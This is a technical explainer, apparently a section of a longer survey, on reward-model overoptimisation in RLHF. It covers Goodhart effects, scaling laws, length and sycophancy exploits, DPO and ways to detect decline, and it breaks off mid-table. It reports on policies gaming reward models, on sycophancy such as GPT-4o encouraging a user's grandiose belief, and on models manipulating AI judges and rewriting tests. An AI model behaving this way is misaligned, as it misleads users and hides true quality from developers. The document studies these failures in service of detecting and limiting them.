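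Because the fraction is always positive, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Quality improves less than the scores do, but more optimisation still helps. For independent error with any distribution, there is a weaker guarantee that selecting high scores can't lower average quality below its starting level, because a good answer needs less upward error than a poor one to clear the same threshold. If a policy ends up worse than it started, the reward model's errors must therefore depend on what the answers are like.

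A reward model can also rely on a feature that accompanies quality without causing it, which the taxonomy calls causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Gao and colleagues expected this to look similar to regressional Goodhart in their data, with scores rising faster than quality.

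### Leaving the training data

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the policy towards answers unlike those on which the reward model was trained. In the example of the draft replies to the professor, suppose one apology improves a draft by one point and each further apology makes it half a point worse. Every draft in the training data has no apology or one, so the reward model learns to add a point per apology. It orders every training pair correctly, and would do the same on held-out pairs of the same kind. But among drafts with at least one apology, it scores those with more apologies higher when they are worse. A policy that learns to apologise four times earns a score of 4, but its drafts have a quality of −0.5, which is worse than drafts with no apology.

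In this example, quality falls because the relationship between score and quality reverses outside the training data. Random error would only have weakened the relationship.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the two main forms of optimisation, reach such answers differently. Best-of-n can return a draft with four apologies only if the reference policy sometimes writes one, while reinforcement learning can change the policy step by step until it writes one.

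Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy can earn more reward on new prompts too. Scoring the policy's answers to new prompts with the same reward model therefore won't reveal the problem.

### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring the decline precisely takes more judgements than people can affordably supply, so Gao and colleagues used a model in their place. The gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers written by the policy, always choosing the answer with the higher gold score. The researchers kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They left out two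 smaller ones that performed near chance.)

The main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations. The researchers optimised it against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO without a KL penalty in others, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. They shifted the rewards so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold rewards to have a variance of one.

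They described the results in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. For best-of-n, KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples, as $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues associate $\alpha$ with regressional Goodhart, which makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward. They associate $\beta$ mostly with extremal Goodhart, which eventually makes gold reward fall.

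Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

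The values in the table are illustrative, not the fitted ones. The last column shows where gold reward has fallen back to its starting level.

| Method | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | KL at peak (nats) | Gold reward at peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 55 |
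| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |

Lowering $\beta$ by a fifth makes the best-of-n peak a quarter higher and moves it 56% further from the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, the same change moves the peak 2.7 times as far away, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for that distance. A small error in estimating $\beta$ would therefore cause a large error in the estimated best stopping point for an online run.

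The number of samples needed limits the damage that best-of-n can do. With $\beta = 0.25$, a developer reaches the peak at about 150 samples per prompt, but would need about 24 million to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ increased at a roughly steady rate.

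The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong near the start of training, but the alternatives that the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse. Neither formula predicts the proxy reward, which the researchers couldn't model satisfactorily.

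KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence for the same improvement. The two methods' curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier seen the same pattern with human judges, who found summaries from best-of-n and PPO similar in quality at a given average reward, even though the PPO policy was further from the starting model.

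### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks in gold reward. For best-of-n, both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, $\ln d$ is zero, so $\beta$ drops out of the formula. If the fit holds that early, small and large reward models produce about the same gold reward at first, and a developer can infer little from early gains about how soon the decline will come.

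Policy size mattered less. Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

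Later work supports the general shape of the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and their theory explains why the curves initially rise with the square root of KL divergence. *Nemotron-Cascade* compared two reward models, and its results also fit the finding that larger ones hold up better under optimisation. But Wen and colleagues found that how far quality falls depends on the choice of gold model.

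The finding about policy size is harder to generalise, because it rests on two sizes of a model from 2020. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how risks change with model size and finds mixed evidence on overoptimisation. In one study it cites, more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold once policies could actively manipulate the reward model, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulating AI judges and rewriting tests among the strategies of current models. Today's policies may therefore overoptimise faster than smaller ones.

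The synthetic set-up probably also makes reward models look safer than they are. The gold model's labels contained none of the noise that inconsistent human raters introduce. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have shared blind spots, which wouldn't show up in the gold score.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows that a gold score can be far from the truth. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it selected an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it selected an answer about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

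### Rare errors and uneven errors

The claim that regressional Goodhart can't make quality fall assumes that errors aren't too extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, extremely high scores are rare, but not rare enough for a policy to incur a large KL penalty by producing them more often.

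Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing an answer that scores above 1,000, and that the policy learns to write such answers 1% of the time. Its average score rises by at least 10 points or so. The cost in KL divergence is only about

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \times \ln 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}$$

The other 99% of the policy's answers are unchanged, so average quality has hardly changed. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats, because the reference policy would almost never score above 1,000.

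Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such policies become no better than the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem does not show that training will find such policies, and they cannot exist if the reward has an upper limit.

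Light-tailed, independent error is much less dangerous. In the exact solution of the training objective, an answer's probability is multiplied by

$$e^{(g+z)/\beta} = e^{g/\beta} \times e^{z/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is now the KL coefficient. The two factors act separately, so the policy favours good answers just as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only adds to the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, average quality then rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no limit.

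To see which case applies in practice, the researchers measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores looked normally distributed, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from the original model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points. A better search might find worse errors, and these reward models are old and small, but these results show no sign of catastrophic Goodhart.

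If the errors in Gao and colleagues' proxies were also light-tailed, extreme luck can't explain why gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think that the errors depended on quality, so that the features that earned undeserved points also made answers worse. (They allow that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

Dependence can do harm even when the reward model is right on average at every level of quality. The following calculation uses an example from the same paper. Quality is standard normal. The reward model scores the best and worst answers exactly, but on answers within one point of average it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Keep only the answers that score above 1.1, and their average quality is 0.74. Raise the threshold to 3, and it falls to 0.34, because about 97% of the answers that remain are middling ones that got lucky. (Kwa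 and colleagues say that average quality tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It should instead recover slowly towards 1, since luck of this kind still favours the better of the middling answers.)

If a reward model's scores are precise for excellent answers but noisy for mediocre ones, overrated mediocre answers will fill the top of its ranking. A developer should therefore check whether the reward model is noisier on some kinds of answer than on others.

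### The same decline with human judges

The clearest evidence that overoptimisation isn't an artefact of synthetic gold models came two years before Gao and colleagues' experiment. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, an earlier version of their final one. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far from it, then asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

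Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences, a result that independent error can't produce.

The paper includes samples from a policy that had moved 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final policies. This policy's summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", continues with question marks and misspelled complaints, and ends with "pls". Summaries about a broken fridge, a dishonest roommate and a talkative girlfriend follow almost the same template, mostly ending in a plea for help. The paper notes that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.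 The policy had kept the content that the reward model judged reliably and filled the rest with phrases that raised the score.

Another test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. Many posts in the training data did ask for advice, so the model had probably learned that good summaries end with a question. That rule would do little harm among ordinary summaries, but a strongly optimised policy can end every summary with a question.

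The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model did much better on this test, preferring the version with the question only 25% of the time. But it was worse at penalising repetition, preferring a post's title written once to the same title written twice in only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the smaller model. A larger reward model can make fewer errors overall and still have a new one that the policy can learn to exploit.

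### Length, formatting and flattery

The template in those summaries was specific to one reward model, but some exploits are common. Wang and colleagues list long answers, elaborate formatting, exaggerated politeness and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They attribute these exploits to compressing many qualities into a single score, which still reflects surface features that often accompany quality. A policy can learn to add a list or another paragraph more easily than it can learn to reason better, so it learns the surface features first.

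Of these, length is the easiest to measure. Stiennon and colleagues report how often labellers and their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model chose the longer of two summaries:

| Pairs compared | Labellers chose the longer | Reward model chose the longer |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 1.3B supervised policy | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7B supervised policy | 56.9% | 60.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 55.8% | 59.8% |
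| News summaries, 6.7B supervised policy | 62.4% | 64.7% |

The reward model favoured longer summaries slightly more than people did in three of the four rows, though the gap is clearly larger than chance would explain only in the second. More importantly, people favoured longer summaries too, which was partly reasonable because a longer summary can cover more of the post. But length differences explained about a third of the lead that the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback had over its supervised counterpart.

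Optimisation turns a weak preference into a strong one, as with the brief and detailed replies to the professor. Suppose that when two answers are equally good but one is 50 words longer, raters choose the longer one 60% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the longer answer's odds by about 58. If the reward model keeps adding points at the same rate, 100 extra words multiply the odds by more than 3,000. Raters might well dislike an answer with 500 extra words, but the reward model won't reflect that unless its training data include such answers.

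Measuring a reward model's agreement with raters would not expose the raters' own bias towards length. A reward model that reproduces this bias agrees with them more often than one that ignores length, so a developer who selects for agreement will tend to choose the biased model. Agreement measures the gap between the reward model and the raters, but not the gap between the raters' choices and what would actually serve users. Measuring the second gap requires another standard, such as checking the facts in an answer or asking users later whether it helped. Gao and colleagues' experiment covers only the first gap, because the gold model's preferences were correct by definition.

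Similarly, a rater with two minutes per comparison may reasonably take headings and bullet points as signs of care. A policy trained on the resulting choices may learn to write lists, as in the *R-Align* example.

Flattery is harder to detect because a rater who wrote the prompt may sincerely prefer the answer that agrees with them. According to Lambert, preference data can reinforce flattery by giving support and confidence more weight than accuracy. He cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called it powerful and encouraged the belief. OpenAI presumably had far more preference data than any of the academic studies described here.

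Larger models are not clearly less prone to the problem. Canale cites a recent study of the Qwen2.5-VL vision-language models in which visual sycophancy rose from 72.4% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 95.3% in the 72-billion-parameter one, while reliance on language shortcuts fell from 27.5% to 4.7%. Canale also tested text-only Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training effort needed to reduce sycophancy to a fixed level grew as roughly the 0.89 power of model size, which would mean nearly eight times the effort for a model ten times as large. However, the estimate was too uncertain to show whether effort grows more slowly than model size.

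These figures describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the sycophancy came from optimising a reward model. The evidence on length is more direct because Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers grow longer during online training.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues tested whether optimisation can also worsen outputs with offline methods such as DPO, which never query a reward model on new answers. They studied DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss becomes zero once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers is large enough. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL coefficient for each combination of method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

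All three methods showed the familiar pattern of win rates rising and then declining as the coefficient fell and the policies moved further from the reference policy. Trends were similar with a different model, Gemma 2 2B, and with a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when GPT-4 win rates replaced gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference policy, but they don't show which formula describes this pattern.

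The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was much less prone to it and showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly matters, but that larger reward models are less prone to overoptimisation. In DPO and related methods the policy is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. The difference between the two models may therefore be an effect of reward model size, which would be consistent with both findings.

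Small models also relied more on length. An answer's length alone predicted the implicit reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger two. Policies held close to the reference policy also relied more on length, perhaps because a model with little room to change learns the simplest feature first. Adding a correction for length to the training objective changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, evidently because the policy had other features to exploit. The correction may have made the decline worse.

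Offline training can make outputs worse by shifting probability to answers that nobody compared, as in the three-answer example. An online policy, unlike an offline one, searches for answers that the reward model overrates. The decline is hard to detect from ordinary training statistics. For a model of a given size, neither the implicit reward's accuracy nor the training loss had a clear relationship with the win rate.

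Policies allowed to move further from the reference policy often performed best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. A developer who runs DPO for one full pass over the data and keeps the final checkpoint may therefore have trained past the best one, even without any online training.

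## How much optimisation can a given amount of preference data support?

Gold reward rises and then falls as a policy moves away from the reference policy, so a reward model can be reliable for a short run and unreliable for a longer one. More preference data should increase the distance over which a developer can trust the reward model, and researchers have recently tried to establish by how much.

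### The first few thousand comparisons

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them achieved little. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to begin improving, although the researchers say this contradicts some of their other internal results.

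Training the reward model repeatedly on the same comparisons did not change gold reward after optimisation. With 2,000 comparisons, the loss was 0.686 after one pass and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655, and gold reward was substantially higher.

The experiments also gave weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand best-of-n optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. But the coefficients of the gold reward curves didn't vary with the amount of data in a clean, predictable way, so a developer can't use these results to predict how much further a policy could be optimised with ten times as many comparisons.

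### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a law in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Their model is deliberately simple. There is a large pool of possible answers, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The reference policy chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their quality, so on average it gets an average answer. The optimised policy can use the comparisons to choose. Its expected gain over the reference policy, $\Delta$, then satisfies

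$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, and the smaller bound applies.

1. **Divergence.** A policy that gives better answers more often has to move away from the reference policy. When quality is normally distributed, raising its average by $\Delta$ costs at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats. A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and 8 nats at most four.
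2. **Data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can't expect more than average quality from those. At best it finds the best of the $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average.

No cleverer way of training the reward model can get round the second limit, because the proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly.

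To get a policy close to these limits, one can take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair. With 10,000 comparisons, this gives a complete ranking of 141 answers, the best of which should be about 2.6 standard deviations above average. If the labels are noisy, ranking the answers by number of wins works nearly as well once there are enough answers. For large budgets, the gain from this method is within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit.

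Having to choose all the pairs in advance is a real restriction. With error-free labels, a knockout tournament could use the same 10,000 comparisons to find the best of 10,001 answers, at about 3.9 standard deviations above average, but the pairs in each round would depend on the results of the previous one.

### What sets the budget

The two limits meet when $K$ is about $\log(pM)$, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget at that rate. A smaller budget underuses the data, and a larger one can't raise the attainable gain.

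When $p = 1$, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to 1,000,000, then raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8. This increases the budget by half and the attainable gain by about 22%.

The parameter $p$ is a stylised measure of how well preference data generalise from one prompt to another. If $p = 0.01$, the same increase in data raises $\log(pM)$ from 4.6 to 9.2, and the attainable gain rises by 41%. A dataset that generalises poorly supports less optimisation, but adding comparisons to it increases the attainable gain more.

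A developer knows $M$ but not $p$, and $p$ can affect the budget more. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts had 6 to 36 comparisons each, for a total of between 0.2 and 1.2 million. Across that range, $\log M$ varies by only 1.8 nats, from 12.2 to 14.0, while lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.001 would shrink the budget by 6.9 nats.

In this model, exceeding the budget is harmless. The ideal reward model gives an average score to any answer that nobody compared, so training doesn't push the policy towards such answers, and the gain levels off without falling. Real reward models sometimes give these answers high scores, even though the answers may be much worse than average.

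In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a similar problem in which nearly all possible outcomes are far worse than those an untrained agent would produce. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent then does great harm unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. Each comparison supplies at most one bit of this information. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the harm and still produces valuable outcomes.

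Their paper is about highly capable agents acting in complex environments, but its assumption about outcomes also suits text, since most possible strings of words are nonsense. A language model optimised further than its preference data supports can therefore lose much more than Aouad and colleagues' model implies.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter policy to generate 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and formed 300 pairs per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons (two prompts) to 300,000 (all 1,000). They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest gold reward reached. They did this both with best-of-n and by reweighting the 8,192 answers according to the exact solution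 of the KL-penalised objective.

For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. For the larger proxies, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 98.9% and 97.2%. When the researchers added realistic noise, which reversed 33.6% of the labels, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ law explained about 95% of the variation for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and 95% to 96% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The four sets of gold scores they examined in detail weren't normally distributed, so the law doesn't seem to depend closely on the assumption of normality.

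These results are good evidence that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves are hard to distinguish because they differ by at most about 4% of their total rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The larger proxies favoured the square root when the labels were noise-free.

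The fitted curves also had a free intercept, so they don't confirm the 22% in the example above, which assumes that the gain is strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fits describe the height of the peak, but a developer setting a budget needs to know where the peak occurs. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples reaches only 8.0 nats, while $\log M$ for the largest dataset is 12.6. If $p$ is close to 1, the recommended budget for that dataset is larger than any the researchers tried.

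It is also unclear why the law fits. In the theory, the policy gains only by choosing answers that somebody has compared, but the proxies in the experiment scored new answers to new prompts, so all the gain came from generalisation. The theory can still apply if its "answers" stand for kinds of answer, such as a short refusal or a worked solution, but nobody knows how many kinds a dataset covers. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the experiment also didn't test whether more comparisons on the same prompts would have worked as well.

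Both optimisation methods only selected from answers that the reference policy had generated. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training, human preferences and adaptive collection of comparisons to future work.

### Small distances can hide large errors

Even a correct KL budget wouldn't guarantee that the reward model's errors stay small. Theorists often measure the risk with a coverage coefficient, which compares the new policy's probabilities with the reference policy's:

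$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the new policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. $C$ is 1 when the two policies are identical.

The earlier policy that raised a one-in-a-billion answer to a probability of 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, has a coverage coefficient of about 100,000, so its average error can be 316 times $\varepsilon$. If the reward model overrates that one answer by 1,000 points and scores everything else perfectly, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.03, but the average error under the new policy is 10 points. Testing the reward model on the reference policy's answers would almost certainly reveal no error.

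Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. They use the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C-1)/2$ and would be about 50,000 for this policy.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) also warns that a small KL divergence can hide a very large change in an answer's probability. But it shows that online training has a safeguard that DPO lacks. If reward scores always lie between $-R$ and $R$, the ideal policy under a KL coefficient $\beta$ can't be more than $2R/\beta$ nats from the reference policy. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 20 nats. So online training needs good coverage only within this distance, while DPO needs it for every policy it might produce.

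Another approach is to make the reward estimate cautious. If an answer appears in only one comparison and wins by luck, ordinary reward model training may give it a very high score, and a policy that always picks the top-scoring answer will then pick it. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a case with four possible answers where such a policy's average reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible, however many comparisons there are.

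Their pessimistic alternative scores each policy under the reward function least favourable to it, among those reasonably consistent with the data, and chooses the policy with the highest score. In the same example, its shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so four times as much data halves the shortfall.

This is much faster than the logarithmic law allows, because the assumptions about generalisation are so different. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so a comparison between two answers can improve the estimate for every other answer. In Aouad and colleagues' model, knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help predict the quality of the next. Real reward models presumably generalise to a degree somewhere in between.

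The pessimistic guarantee also requires the data to cover the features of the answers a good policy would give. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a fixed dataset is unlikely to provide enough coverage for state-of-the-art models.

Even the growth rate of the budget depends on the theory. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a good policy. One part of the bound shrinks as $C/n$, where $C$ is the good policy's coverage coefficient, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, because more samples are also more likely to include an overrated answer. The two parts balance when $n$ is proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

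If $\varepsilon$ falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' linear setting, the best $n$ grows only as the cube root of $M$. A hundred times as much data then adds about 1.5 nats to the budget, compared with 4.6 under Aouad and colleagues' rule. The smaller figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, so it may be too cautious for an ordinary reward model. Huang, Block and their coauthors add that it may be impossible in practice to know where overoptimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

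### Why a nat buys less in reinforcement learning

A developer who finds a safe KL limit with best-of-n can't use the same number for reinforcement learning, which needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Best-of-n changes the probabilities of whole answers only according to their scores. Reinforcement learning adjusts weights that affect every answer, and many of the resulting changes have no effect on reward. A policy that used to begin half its answers with "Sure" and now begins all of them that way has added 0.69 nats of KL divergence, perhaps with no increase in reward.

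The difference grows with answer length. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats, regardless of answer length.

The usual formula for best-of-n, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, can also overstate the distance. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound. If the reference policy has only four equally likely answers to a prompt, best-of-n can move at most 1.4 nats from it, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples.

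Budgets don't transfer reliably between training methods either. When Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, DPO moved it 69 nats from the reference policy and achieved a win rate of 44.4%. A hybrid method, which adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples, moved it 49 nats and achieved a win rate of 50.5%. A limit of 50 nats would have stopped the worse run and allowed the better one, but nobody could have derived that limit from the number of comparisons.

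The logarithmic law is most useful to a developer who has already measured where gold reward peaks for one reward model, because the law does not predict that first peak. With best-of-n and the same policy, ten times as many comparisons of the same kind might justify up to about 2.3 more nats, if the unknown constant in the law is close to one.

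## How can overoptimisation be detected during a run?

Developers can't calculate in advance how far a policy can move before its answers get worse, so they have to watch for the decline during training. The proxy reward can keep rising during that decline, and outside synthetic experiments there is no gold reward to compare it with. Developers can use several substitutes, but each misses some kinds of error.

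### A second reward model

The nearest equivalent to gold reward is the score from a reward model that the policy never trains on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic split their comparisons into two equal halves and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They used PPO to maximise the train model's score and tracked both scores as the policy changed. They repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

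The train and test models' average scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the train model's average was higher. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models are more robust. Larger test models also separated strong policies from weak ones more clearly. A small test model takes less compute to run but may not show the change.

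To give the two scores a common zero point, Bai and colleagues subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples.

Even then, the gap between the scores captures only part of the error. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality $g$, an error $s$ that both models share, and an error $e$ that belongs to one model alone:

$$r_{\text{train}} - r_{\text{test}} = (g + s + e_{\text{train}}) - (g + s + e_{\text{test}}) = e_{\text{train}} - e_{\text{test}}$$

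Any error that the train and test scores share cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the train score rises by 4 points during a run, the test score by 3 and true quality by 1, the gap between the two scores grows by only 1 point, even though the train score overstates the improvement by 3.

Two models trained on random halves of a dataset share many errors. Their labels come from the same raters, with the same weakness for long or flattering answers. Both halves also have the same gaps. If no draft in the dataset contains more than one apology, both models have to extrapolate to score a draft with four, and they will probably do so in similar ways if they started from the same pretrained network. Bai and colleagues say their experiments are inconclusive for this reason. A test model with a different base model, different raters or comparisons of more recent answers should share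 fewer errors.

A gap between the train and test reward models' scores does not prove that quality has fallen. Even harmless random errors produce one, because the policy selects for answers that the train model happens to overrate. A test score that stops rising is more worrying. Halving the data to train two models also lowers each one's accuracy by about one percentage point, going by Stiennon and colleagues' figures.

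### Asking people

Bai and colleagues consider it more rigorous to save snapshots of the policy during training and have people compare them. In their tests, a crowdworker talked with two models at once and picked the better reply at every turn. The comparison is blind if workers don't know which snapshot wrote which reply.

If two checkpoints are equally good, each should win half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change from 50%, at the 5% significance level, a developer needs

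$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 785 \text{ pairs}$$

The number depends heavily on the design of the test:

| What the developer wants to detect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
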